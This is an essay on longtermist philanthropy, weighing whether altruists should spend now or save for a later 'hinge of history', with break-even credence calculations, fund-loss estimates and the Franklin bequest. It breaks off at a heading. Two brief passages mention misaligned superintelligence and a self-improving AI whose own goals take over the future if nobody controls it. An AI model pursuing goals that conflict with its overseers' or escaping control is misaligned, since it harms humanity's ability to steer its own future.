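# Acting as if the present is pivotal when it probably is not

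## The question and the ideas it rests on

An altruist can spend her money on good works now, or invest it so that she, or someone she trusts, can spend more later. For people concerned mainly with the very distant future, the choice depends a good deal on whether the present is pivotal, meaning a time when actions could settle the long-term future, whether or not anyone knows it then. If the next few decades are pivotal, money that stays invested until they are over will come too late. If the pivotal time is centuries away, money spent today may do little for the people who live through it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that the pivotal period, which he called the hinge of history, has already begun, but others find this very unlikely.

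Suppose an altruist agrees with the doubters and thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the present is pivotal. She has to decide this year whether to fund research on preventing engineered pandemics or leave the money invested. If she acted on what is most likely, she would leave it invested. But if the present were pivotal, an enormous amount would depend on what people do now. The wager is the argument, made by some writers, that this possibility is reason enough to spend the money.

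### Longtermism, credence and expected value

The background view is longtermism, which holds that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or at least matter greatly, in deciding what to do. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe a mild version, on which improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, uses a stronger version, on which actions are good or bad mainly because of their long-run effects. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, he compared the mild version to environmentalism, since a longtermist is particularly concerned about the long-term future as an environmentalist is about the environment. Much of the appeal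 of both versions comes from the scale of the future. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and a civilisation that spread to other stars could last far longer. If the welfare of the people who live then counts as much as ours, nearly all the value at stake is in the future.

Longtermism does not settle when to act, though if anything it favours delay. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that waiting a few centuries loses only a tiny part of a future that may last billions of years, while invested money grows. So a longtermist starts with a presumption in favour of saving, which only an exceptional present would overturn. Many longtermists do think the present is exceptional. MacAskill's impression in 2019 was that many of those he knew put the chance that this century is the most influential ever at more than 30%. But longtermism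 does not depend on this view, and MacAskill himself defends longtermism while doubting that the present is so special.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by one's credence that it will happen. MacAskill gives an example that fits the altruist's choice. Her best option today would produce 1 unit of good. She thinks a future person to whom she might pass the money has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2 units, and will otherwise have one worth 0.5 units. Passing the money on has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so she should pass it on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, so she should spend the money herself.

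If the chance is 40%, the expected value is 1.1, and she should still pass the money on, even though she thinks the future person will probably do worse with it than she would. She acts as if the future person will do better without believing it. OscarD (2025) compares this to buying insurance in *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum. A householder who insures against fire expects that her house will not burn down, and she would be wrong to conclude from having a policy that a fire is likely. Similarly, someone could pay for urgent work while believing that the present is probably not pivotal.

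Acting as if a claim were true also comes in degrees. The householder pays a premium. She does not move out.

### Parfit's claim and two reasons for it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries will be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people act wisely over the next few centuries. He went furthest in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, where he said it now seems fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only humans could found a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and the present may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it".

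MacAskill observes that the books contain no argument for the claim. The talk contains a brief argument that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger will ease once people have settled others. The claim still has influential supporters. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Hinge of history* (2022) names the philosopher Toby Ord and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky among those who endorse it outright. Supporters usually accept the claim for one of two reasons.

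One of these ideas is the time of perils, the claim that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds gaining the power to destroy themselves, with only some learning restraint in time to survive. On Earth the period began with nuclear weapons, and advances in biology may soon allow someone to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. It would end when our wisdom had caught up with our technology, or when people had settled enough planets to make civilisation less fragile. Ord, who defends this view in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. He attributes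 almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans whose goals conflict with theirs.

High risk today is not enough to make the present special. If the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more. If the risk stays high forever, the future is probably short, and there is much less to save. With a steady one-in-ten chance of extinction per century, humanity could expect only about ten more centuries. The argument therefore depends as much on a forecast that risk will fall in later centuries as on the present danger. It also has to be possible to reduce the present risk at a reasonable cost.

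The other reason is value lock-in. Some technology may let the people or machines in control when it arrives keep their values in force indefinitely, and so steer all later civilisation. MacAskill associates the best-known version with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In their scenario, an AI learns to improve its own intelligence, each improvement helps it make the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. The goals of whoever controls it, from a single dictator to the whole world, then determine what becomes of every resource within reach. If nobody controls it, its own goals do. In a more general version, which MacAskill's 2019 post credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, the crucial step is any technique for engineering the motives of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering or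 advanced brainwashing.

A lock-in need not kill anyone. On the Bostrom–Yudkowsky version, almost everything that matters for the future happens within a few decades or a century, whereas the time of perils could last several centuries. If the perils last three hundred years, the altruist can invest her money for a hundred years and still help, with a larger sum, but waiting that long would be too late if a lock-in happened thirty years from now.

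### Influential times and pivotal times

Parfit's words "important" and "critical" are too vague to settle a question about spending. MacAskill replaces them with "influentialness", the expected good done by spending a unit of resources on direct work at a given time. The hinge hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time in history. To compare two dates, MacAskill's 2019 post asks whether you would rather give an extra unit of resources, which must be spent on direct work, to a longtermist living at the first date or the second. The date you choose is the more influential.

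Influentialness also appears in a model of philanthropy by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the expected good done at a given time depends on how much money the philanthropist spends, how quickly extra money loses its effect, and influentialness, which is a scale factor for the opportunities at that time.

Influence here means what a person could do with her resources, which may have little to do with how eventful the period is. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but one altruist might have had more effect in the seventeenth, when there were about a fifth as many people. A person can also be influential without taking the opportunity. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and who could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if she never spoke to him.

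How influential a time is depends heavily on what the person living in it knows, so a pivotal time may not be an influential one. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no means of finding this out. The hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time, but not an influential one, because he could not use his resources to do much expected good. The same could be true of us. Someone who is sure that this century is pivotal might still be right to save her money. People today may understand so little about the consequences of their actions, or about what is worth wanting, that better-informed successors would do more good with it, even at a less pivotal time.

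The probabilities in the definition are our own. If a donor thinks she has a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, and that some later person would have an 80% chance, she should hand it over and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to do so. MacAskill admits that it is rather cold-hearted to treat future people in this calculation as "machines for converting resources into good outcomes". In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, Mogensen (2022) argues that if we judge a past person's options by our own probabilities, her ignorance does not reduce the good she could have done. Yet MacAskill counts her as less influential because she was ignorant. Mogensen suggests using her beliefs to work out what she would have chosen in trying to do the most good, and ours to work out what that choice was worth. This seems to be what MacAskill needs, and it also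 fits the case of the later person.

Only direct spending counts towards influentialness. MacAskill contrasts it with investment, which for him includes spending time to increase the number of impartial altruists as well as investing money. A patient strategy may therefore consist of buying shares or recruiting people, while an urgent strategy consists of direct work now. Mogensen doubts that the line is clear. It would be strange if spending time on recruitment were investment and spending money on it were not. If the term covered every use of resources for the sake of a distant payoff, nearly everything a longtermist does would be investment, and there would be no choice left to discuss. The distinction is clear enough for most purposes, though some cases fall somewhere in between, such as a grant to train young researchers in pandemic prevention.

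A different objection from Mogensen bears directly on the wager. MacAskill's precise statement of the hinge hypothesis is that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. If we knew this to be true, we would know that humanity will not die out for a very long time, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Acting as if it were true would then mean neglecting the risks that made Parfit call the period dangerous. The sensible remedy, which Mogensen considers, is to say that the number of future people is astronomical in expectation. A vast future is then possible, but people alive now might lose it.

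In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping the concept altogether. They assess six definitions from the literature and one of their own, and find that none meets all three of their criteria, which concern human agency, relevance to decisions and implications for resources. They also argue that strong action against existential risks does not require the present to be the most critical moment in history. That seems right for someone deciding whether pandemics deserve attention at all. But choosing between spending now and saving for later requires comparing the present with later times, which is hard to do without some measure like MacAskill's.

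### Why MacAskill thinks the hinge hypothesis unlikely

If civilisation survives and spreads, nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to be born. MacAskill argues that, before looking at the evidence, a person should treat herself as equally likely to be anyone who ever lives, and so should think it extremely unlikely that she is among the most influential. The evidence that might change her mind consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened yet. When such arguments lead people to conclude that their own time matters most, he thinks a mistake in the reasoning is the more likely explanation. He cites the Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He also argues that influence has grown over time. A well-educated European of 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had never heard of most existential risks and regarded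 slavery as natural. We would rather she had passed her money on to us than spent it as she thought best. Since knowledge and moral understanding will probably go on improving, later people may well wish we had passed our money on to them. MacAskill grants that the present is unusual, above all in its rapid economic growth, and that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but he sees no strong reason to think they are alive now.

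Others, including Shlegeris (2020) and Häggström (2025), think credence in the hinge hypothesis need not be low. According to OscarD, they hold that living so early in history, and so close to events like the first advanced AI, makes the hypothesis much less surprising.

A donor convinced by MacAskill still has to decide what to do with her money, and his 2019 post doesn't settle that. He found it plausible that significant resources should still go to the activities that would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, whether one's credence in it is 30% or just 0.1%.

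## The argument that a low credence is enough

In a forum post of October 2025, OscarD argues that it is prudent to act as if the hinge hypothesis were true, even for a donor whose credence in it is below 50%. He reasons that if the present is the hinge of history and people invest patiently, they will miss it, which could make an existential catastrophe more likely or deprive humanity of a flourishing future. If the present is not the hinge and people act urgently, the mistake is far less bad, because they still have many years, perhaps millions, in which to save for the real hinge.

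He regards the first premise as obvious. Once the hinge has passed, no later opportunity will be as good, and later ones may be worse by orders of magnitude. If civilisation is by then well on its way to a near-best future, money can improve little, and if humanity has died out, nobody will be left to spend it. But the hinge hypothesis alone doesn't establish the premise, because it only ranks the present above other times. If a pound did 1% more good now than in the next-best century, the present would still be the hinge of history, but missing it would make almost no difference. The premise needs the present to be far ahead of later times, as it would be if extinction or a lock-in were close.

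OscarD is less sure of the second premise. If the real hinge is a few decades away, people who act urgently now could run down their money and political influence just before they need them. If it is a thousand or a million years away, a false alarm probably matters little, because resources are hard to preserve for that long and people who overspend for a decade or a century have plenty of time to notice the mistake and start saving. He adds that even someone in a hurry should not spend everything in a single year.

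OscarD also worries that the argument lets an altruist skip the hard work of judging how history is likely to go and simply act on the hypothesis with the higher stakes. He writes that this "feels a bit like cheating". It reminds him of the presumptuous philosopher, a character in a thought experiment who is supremely confident that the world is large because his own existence is evidence that there are many observers. OscarD admits that he has no very satisfying answer, but he accepts the conclusion because he thinks our actions should depend on the stakes as well as the probabilities.

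He also doesn't say how low the credence can go. He thinks 10% is very different from 1% or 0.1%, and he would like someone to simulate many possible futures, with assumptions about how influence changes over time, what investments return and how quickly savings drift from their purpose. This might supply realistic numbers, but the threshold itself can be calculated with a little algebra.

### The break-even credence

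Let p be the altruist's credence that the present is pivotal. She can act urgently, which is a mistake if the present is not pivotal, or wait, which is a mistake if it is. The table shows how much each choice loses compared with the better choice in the same column.

| | The present is pivotal (credence p) | The present is not pivotal (credence 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act urgently** | No loss | False alarm: loses B |
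| **Wait** | Missed hinge: loses A | No loss |

Waiting has an expected loss of p × A, and acting urgently has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. She should act urgently when the first is larger, and rearranging gives

p > B / (A + B).

The right-hand side is the break-even credence. If a missed hinge loses 100 units of value and a false alarm loses 5, the break-even credence is 5/105, or about 4.8%. An altruist who thinks there is a 1% chance that the present is pivotal should wait, because the expected loss is 1 unit from waiting and 4.95 from acting urgently. If a missed hinge loses 1,000 units and a false alarm loses 1, the break-even credence falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The same altruist should now act, because the expected loss is 10 units from waiting and 0.99 from acting urgently. She would be almost indifferent at a credence of exactly 0.1%, the lowest that MacAskill mentioned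 in 2019.

The break-even credence depends only on how bad a missed hinge is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, it is 50%, so OscarD's conclusion that a credence below 50% can be enough requires only that a missed hinge be worse. That is a weak result for anyone whose credence is far below 50%. At a credence of 1%, acting as if the present is pivotal makes sense only if a missed hinge is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 0.1% it must be more than 999 times as bad. Someone who knows only that a false alarm is "far less bad" cannot tell whether either condition holds.

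A is only the part of the future's value that her own action would save, and it is easy to overestimate A by confusing it with the value of the whole future. Suppose a good future is worth 10 billion units and, if the present is pivotal, her grant would raise the chance of getting it by one in 100 million. Then A is 100 units. For many people, A is zero. MacAskill points out that even if the present offers extraordinary opportunities to protect the long-run future, a rural farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to them. Even a farmer who was certain that the present was pivotal would therefore have no reason to act differently.

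The formula also partly answers OscarD's worry about cheating. An altruist who uses it still has to judge how history is likely to go, because she needs to know how likely the present is to be pivotal, how much she could do about it, and what her money could do later if the present is not pivotal. She would be cheating if she assumed that a large enough A made these questions unnecessary.

### Reasoning about the decisive case

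If B is zero, the break-even credence is also zero, so any credence above zero is enough. This happens when the two options differ in value only if the present is pivotal. The altruist is then right to act as if the present is pivotal, however unlikely she thinks that is, because her choice makes no difference otherwise.

Suppose a voter loses nothing by voting and cares only about which of two candidates wins. Her ballot changes nothing unless the other votes are tied or within one of a tie. Even if she is nearly certain that it will change nothing, she should choose how to vote by thinking only about the case in which it decides the result.

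This reasoning can lead to surprising conclusions. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that a less informed voter who is otherwise indifferent does better to abstain, even when voting is free. In the simplest example, two voters want the same thing and a coin toss breaks ties. One knows which candidate is better, while the other is only 90% sure that it is the incumbent. If the less informed voter backs the incumbent and is right, the informed voter would have elected him without her. If she is wrong, the informed voter backs the challenger, and her ballot forces a coin toss that may keep the worse candidate in office. A vote for either candidate can change the result only if that candidate is the worse one, so she should abstain, even though she would probably have picked the better candidate.

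People who have an opinion can also be in her position. *Aggregating Information by Voting* presents a more general model of the same kind, in which every citizen leans towards one side, yet many ignore their own information and abstain.

An altruist who reasons about the pivotal case should ask, as the voter does, what else would be true in it. If a lock-in is close, other people may know far more about it than she does and may already be working on it. If her efforts would mostly get in their way, A is negative, and urgent action isn't justified however high her credence that the present is pivotal. She can reason about the pivotal case to decide which possibility to plan for, but the best plan may still be to leave the work to others.

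The voter's reasoning fails if her ballot also matters when it does not decide who wins. In *Voting as Communicating*, a citizen who favours a policy far to the left or right can vote for an extreme party that will probably lose and still influence what the winner does in office. Every vote then has some effect, so B in the altruist's terms is no longer zero, and the usual reasoning about decisive votes no longer applies.

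Insurance is a case where B is small but positive. Suppose a householder can insure a £300,000 house for £600 a year. Buying the policy leaves her £600 worse off if there is no fire, and not buying it leaves her £299,400 worse off if the house burns down. The break-even chance of a fire is therefore 600/300,000, or 0.2%. If the real chance is 0.1%, the policy is not worth buying in purely financial terms. She may still be right to buy it, because losing her home could easily be more than 1,000 times as bad for her as losing £600, which would put the break-even chance below 0.1%.

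If an altruist spends her money now, she won't have it if the pivotal time comes later, so her position is closer to the householder's than to the voter's. But the householder's reason for paying more for the policy than it is worth in pounds does not automatically apply to her, because her A and B already measure good done. The gap between them has to come from what her money would achieve now and later.

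### Ruling high stakes in

Three days after OscarD's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell published a more general argument of the same kind. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, almost regardless of how the other 99% is distributed. A grant might do 1 unit of good on a model the altruist is 99% sure of, and 10,000 units on a model to which she gives the remaining 1%, for an expected value of 0.99 + 100, or about 101 units. If new evidence raised her credence in the first model to 99.5%, the expected value would fall to about 51 units, which is still about fifty times what she thinks the grant will probably do. To show that the stakes are low, a critic therefore has to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely, not just that another model is the best guess.

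Chappell draws partly on a point that Toby Ord and two co-authors made in 2010. When an argument gives a tiny probability to some disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than that probability. The same applies to arguments against the hinge hypothesis. In an illustration that Mogensen quotes, MacAskill supposes that a trillion trillion people are still to come, which makes the starting probability that we are among the million most influential one in a million trillion. If that were the altruist's final credence in a pivotal present, a missed hinge would have to be about a million trillion times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting as if the present is pivotal. But suppose she is only 99% sure that this is the right way to reason, and would otherwise put the chance at 10%. Her credence is then at least 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. OscarD reports that Häggström similarly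 argues that reasoning about one's place among all the people who will ever live is difficult, and that nobody should be confident of having even the basics right.

The 10% in that calculation needs its own support. In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, Thorstad (2025) makes roughly the same point about Chappell's 1%.

Chappell's main example is the time of perils hypothesis. Askell and Neth, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, describe a dilemma for people who want to reduce existential risk. Their work achieves little if we are likely to survive anyway, or if the risk will stay high whatever we do. The time of perils hypothesis escapes this dilemma, but Thorstad had earlier argued that it is probably false. Chappell replies that the hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if it is probably false, as long as our credence in it is more than negligible.

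One reader of Chappell's post, tobycrisford, doubted whether such a credence is as modest as it sounds. He imagined two people, one who gives the time of perils a credence of 10% and another who gives it one in a hundred billion billion. The second seems wildly overconfident. But the first seems overconfident about how likely humanity is to die out in the fiftieth century, if it gets that far. The second person can say one in a thousand, whereas the first seems to need a vanishingly small number, because a very long future is possible only if almost every century is almost perfectly safe.

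He later withdrew the objection, because the risk can fall quite slowly and still leave an enormous expected future. Suppose the risk is one in fifty in the fiftieth century, one in a thousand in the thousandth, and 1/N in the Nth, for a civilisation that has lasted that long. The chance of surviving N centuries is then also 1/N. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of centuries,

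1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

and this sum grows without limit. Nobody has to claim at any point that the next century is implausibly safe.

He may have given up too soon. The sum grows very slowly. If it stops after the billion years for which the Earth should stay habitable, it comes to only about 17 centuries, or about 7,000 if the risk in each century is half as large. On the original assumption, the expected future is enormous only if civilisation can outlast the Earth by a vast margin or keeps growing as it ages, for instance by settling other stars. So besides a declining risk, the high-stakes model requires that the decline be fast enough or that civilisation become large enough, and the 1% has to be a credence in all of this together.

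Chappell's rule has an exception when the remaining 99% contains equally high stakes on the other side. When a reader asked whether the 1% claim was literally true, he replied that a small chance of extremely high stakes gives an action high expected stakes, but that other possibilities can outweigh or cancel them. For example, if the pivotal time is still to come, the money a donor spends now might have done a great deal of good then. Chappell accepted this when OscarD offered the hinge hypothesis as an example of the rule. He agreed that a credence below 50% can justify significant action, but he would not act as if the hypothesis were true "in all respects", because some patient philanthropy could also have high stakes if the hinge comes later.

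Anthony DiGiovanni raises a different objection in the same discussion, about people who think we are clueless about the far future, meaning that we cannot tell whether what we do now will make it better or worse. Chappell holds that this possibility makes no difference to what we should do, because being clueless favours neither side. If the altruist also gives some credence to models on which good government and education are more likely to help than harm, she should act on those models. DiGiovanni thinks this may work if being clueless means having an expected value of exactly zero, but it may instead mean having no exact expected value. Suppose the altruist can say only that the expected value of a grant's long-run effect lies somewhere between −1,000 and +1,000 units. Adding 10 units from a more hopeful model gives a range from −990 to +1,010, and she still cannot say whether the grant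 is worth making. For someone in this position, A has no definite sign, so there is no break-even credence to calculate.

### What the wager is about

In the formula, p is the credence that the present is pivotal. OscarD states his argument in terms of the hinge hypothesis, which is a problem on MacAskill's definition because influentialness is already an expected value. The earlier grant has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 units of good and otherwise does 1 unit, so its expected value is about 101. If the altruist expects a later donor to do 50 units of good with the same amount, the present is the more influential of the two times. She can be quite sure of this while thinking it 99% likely that nothing much depends on her, so her credence is not low and the wager does not apply.

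If she expects the later donor to do 200 units of good, the later time is more influential and she should save. She cannot then argue for giving now by citing the 1% chance that the present is decisive and the enormous stakes if it is. That would count the chance twice, since it already supplied 100 of the 101 units she compared with 200.

MacAskill speaks of credences in the hinge hypothesis, and these can make sense. A person may not have worked out everything her own probabilities imply, so she may be unsure how the present compares with later times. But if she uses the small chance that the present is decisive as a reason to act, she should include that chance in the comparison. Whether the present is pivotal is a different kind of question, about what our actions could in fact settle. She can think it unlikely that the present is pivotal and still weigh what follows if it is, without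 counting anything twice.

Mogensen finds an ambiguity in MacAskill's definition that also matters here. Calling the present more influential than the past might mean that direct spending does more good now than it did then, or that its advantage over investing is larger now. Only the second meaning is relevant to whether to spend or save. People in early modern Europe probably had poor opportunities to do good by either direct spending or investing. Mogensen imagines a case in which spending and investing have always done equal amounts of good, and those amounts have risen over time. A donor who looked only at the rise for spending might expect spending to do even more good later and conclude that she should save, although she would do as much good either way. This mistake does not arise in the table, because A and B each compare acting with waiting in the same case.

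The altruist also has to choose a claim that, if true, would allow her action to matter. Mogensen objects that MacAskill's precise statement already includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live. If the altruist used that statement to define the left-hand column of the table, humanity would survive throughout the column, and research on preventing engineered pandemics could not save it from extinction there. As far as survival is concerned, A would be zero for the grant she is considering. Work on steering future values might still have a large A, so the wager would favour that work only because of how the definition was worded.

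Mogensen's remedy, which makes the future population astronomical only in expectation, also weakens the argument that the starting credence must be minute. MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion is based on a known future population. If we don't know how many people will live, we should average the probability over the possible numbers, and short futures contribute most to that average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, the chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is one in 7,700, so the overall chance is at least one in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure. It would still be too low for most donors, since a missed hinge would have to be about 77,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting. But ordinary evidence could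 raise a credence of one in 77,000 to something like 1%, and it is much harder to see how it could raise one in a million trillion that far.

The wager can hold even if the present is neither the most influential time nor the only pivotal one. Suppose an engineered pandemic could end human history this century, and the danger will be twice as great in the next. The next century may then matter more than this one, but money saved for it will be worthless if humanity dies out before it begins. Roussos and colleagues likewise conclude that strong action doesn't require the hinge claim, and they recommend looking at specific risks and decisions instead. The altruist can do this by filling in the table for a particular grant, with what the pandemic research could achieve if the danger comes within twenty years and what the same money could achieve later if it does not.

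## What a false alarm costs

If the pivotal time is still to come, people will have many years to save for it, which is why OscarD thinks a false alarm is mild. But they won't have the money an earlier donor has already spent, or anything it would have earned in the meantime. If as much is at stake at that later time as there would be now, the loss is whatever the money would have done then, which could be more than it can do today.

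MacAskill makes a similar point against people who say it is enough for the present to be enormously influential, even if it is not the most influential time. He replies that if some future time is more influential, longtermists have the obvious alternative of passing their resources on to it.

### Growth and loss

The cost is easiest to calculate if returns do not diminish, so that a thousand pounds does a thousand times as much good as one. (Diminishing returns would usually make a false alarm cheaper.) Suppose a pound spent at a pivotal time does V units of good. Let R be the expected number of pounds that reach a later, equally important hinge for every pound the altruist invests today. A missed hinge then loses V, and a false alarm loses R × V. With these as A and B, the break-even credence is

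R × V / (V + R × V) = R / (1 + R).

If the money just keeps its value (R = 1), the break-even credence is 50%. An altruist whose credence is 1% should act urgently only if R is below 1/99, meaning she expects about 1% of the money's value, or less, to last until the later hinge.

MacAskill's own figures, by contrast, favour waiting. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, £1 becomes about £17,000 in 200 years, and the break-even credence is 99.99%. But few funds last that long. If there is a 2% chance each year that theft, a change of purpose or a financial collapse wipes out the fund, R falls to about 300 and the break-even credence is still 99.7%. The average stays high because the fund would be so large if it survived all 200 years, but the chance of that is less than 2%, so the patient donor, like the urgent one, is relying on an unlikely outcome.

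The table gives the results for a 5% return and several rates of loss.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | R if the hinge is in 30 years | Break-even credence | R if the hinge is in 200 years | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 81% | 17,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.5% | 3.7 | 79% | 6,300 | 99.98% |
| 2% | 2.4 | 70% | 300 | 99.7% |
| 7% | 0.49 | 33% | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 15% | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

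With a 5% return, the fund shrinks if it loses more than about 4.8% a year. If the hinge is 200 years away, a difference of a few percentage points in the yearly loss greatly changes how bad a false alarm is. OscarD thinks resources are hard to preserve for that long and that a false alarm does almost no harm. He is right if the yearly loss is 7%, but if it is 2%, a false alarm is about 300 times as bad as a missed hinge.

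If the later hinge is 30 years away, the wager is hard to justify at every rate in the table. Even a donor with a 10% chance each year of losing her fund needs a credence of 15%. The break-even credence falls to about 5% only when R is about 0.05, which requires a yearly loss of about 14% over 30 years or 6% over 200. So on these assumptions the wager works for someone with a low credence only if her resources mostly cannot reach the later hinge.

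A defender of the wager can reply that if the present is not pivotal, there may be no later hinge either, because no time is pivotal or because the pivotal time has already passed. If the altruist puts the chance of an equally important hinge in 30 years at only one in ten, given that the present is not pivotal, the R of 2.4 in the table becomes 0.24 and the break-even credence falls from 70% to 19%.

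The defender can also question whether £17,000 will do 17,000 times as much good in a much richer world. An altruist hiring researchers, for instance, will have to pay what they earn by then, and her influence may depend on her share of the world's wealth. MacAskill calculates that if returns exceed the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, her share will be about seven times as large after 200 years. A 2% yearly chance of loss reduces her expected share to about one-eighth of what it is now, which puts the break-even credence at 11%. If there is also only a one-in-ten chance of a later hinge, the break-even credence falls to 1.2%. With these two favourable assumptions, the wager begins to look reasonable for someone with a credence of 1% or 2%.

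Money can also keep growing after the donor has given it away. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a hypothetical donor who gives $10 billion to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly. If the recipients invest it all at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion after a century, but they would have no particular reason to spend it on the hinge. Pandemic research is a better example for the defender, because some of its findings may still be useful at a later hinge. If half its value lasts until then, a false alarm loses only (R − 0.5) × V. With an R of 2.4, this lowers the break-even credence from 70% to 65%. If R is below one-half, spending now is better whether or not the present is pivotal.

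### How long funds last and keep their purpose

If a donor is certain that she cannot pass resources a million years into the future, the opportunities people will have then are irrelevant to her decision. MacAskill accepts this, and he considers a restricted hinge hypothesis that compares us only with people who will live over the next 1,000 years. This hypothesis is much less improbable at the outset, because at most hundreds of billions of people will live in that period. He still doubts it. The best reasons for thinking our time special are that growth is unusually fast and that everyone lives on one planet, and both may well remain true for centuries. This complicates the wager, because evidence that raises the altruist's credence that the present is pivotal also raises the chance of a later pivotal time that her savings could reach.

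Estimates of how much would get there are rough. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on how quickly charitable money loses its usefulness, relies on a figure from Philip Trammell, the economist whose model MacAskill uses. Trammell took a "cursory look" at institutions from the past thousand years that meant to last and had fairly well-defined values, and estimated that they lost their money or their purpose at a rate of about 0.5% a year. Confiscation seems to be a small part of the danger. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China expropriated assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018, which works out at about 0.05% a year. Individuals are much less reliable than institutions. Surveys of people in the effective altruism movement suggest that about 10% stop giving each year.

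A quick look at the past thousand years probably misses many institutions that failed early and left little trace, so the true rate may well be higher than 0.5%. But unless the defender's other replies also apply, the rate would have to be about twelve times as high to lower the break-even credence for a hinge 200 years away to 5%. A donor can reduce the risk by splitting her money among trusted people in different countries, since a revolution in one country would take only part of it.

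There is better evidence on what happens when a founder can no longer supervise a fund. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle, 2021) uses tax returns to compare American foundations with and without a living donor. When the last donor died, administrative costs rose by about 12% relative to grants, and the share of assets spent each year fell by about 7%. Since the date of a death is largely chance, Galle concludes that the loss of supervision caused the change, and he suspects that managers were looking after their own comfort and security. Managers who like to preserve a foundation may also refuse to empty it when a distant hinge comes, so their slower spending may not suit a donor who is saving for one.

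American law also limits saving. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its investments each year. If it earns 5%, it does not grow, so over 200 years R is about 0.6 and the break-even credence is 38%, before any other losses. Donor-advised funds, in which an organisation manages accounts for many donors, have no such minimum. Galle reports that about a fifth of these organisations averaged a payout of zero.

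The best-known attempt to save for centuries is Benjamin Franklin's bequest of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which the cities were to lend to young married tradesmen for 200 years. After the first century they could spend three-quarters of the money on public works. Franklin was not sure the plan would hold, and wrote in his will that he had perhaps flattered himself with "a vain Fancy" (Mental Floss, *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia a Fortune*). By 1887 Boston had about $328,000 and Philadelphia $71,000, although both had started with the same sum and instructions. *Ben's Bad Calculation*, in TIME, attributes part of the shortfall to borrowers who defaulted in the mid-nineteenth century.

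Franklin forecast $36 million, and the two funds together had $6.5 million in 1991 (Yenawine, 1995, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*). That was far below the forecast but more than 700 times the original gifts, even though the cities were free to spend most of the money halfway through. Prices rose by far less over those two centuries, so in terms of money, Franklin's R was well above 1.

Franklin's purpose lasted less well. By 1884 only three people were using Boston's fund for the trades he had in mind, and the trustees stopped requiring borrowers to have served an apprenticeship. Between 1960 and 1990 the fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students, which Franklin might have approved of. Critics also accused aldermen of spending the money on junkets. After the first century, Boston took from 1890 to 1904 to agree on what to do with its share. A 14-year delay would use up most of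 a hinge that lasted only twenty years.

In 1936 a later admirer, the millionaire Jonathan Holdeen, put $2.8 million into a series of trusts, some of which were to grow for up to 1,000 years. Pennsylvania's share alone would have come to $424 trillion. A court made the trusts pay out every year so that they could not disrupt the economy of the distant future. For an altruist, then, R may stop rising long before a thousand years are up, because other people will not let a private fund become large enough to control much of the world.

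### Waiting in order to learn

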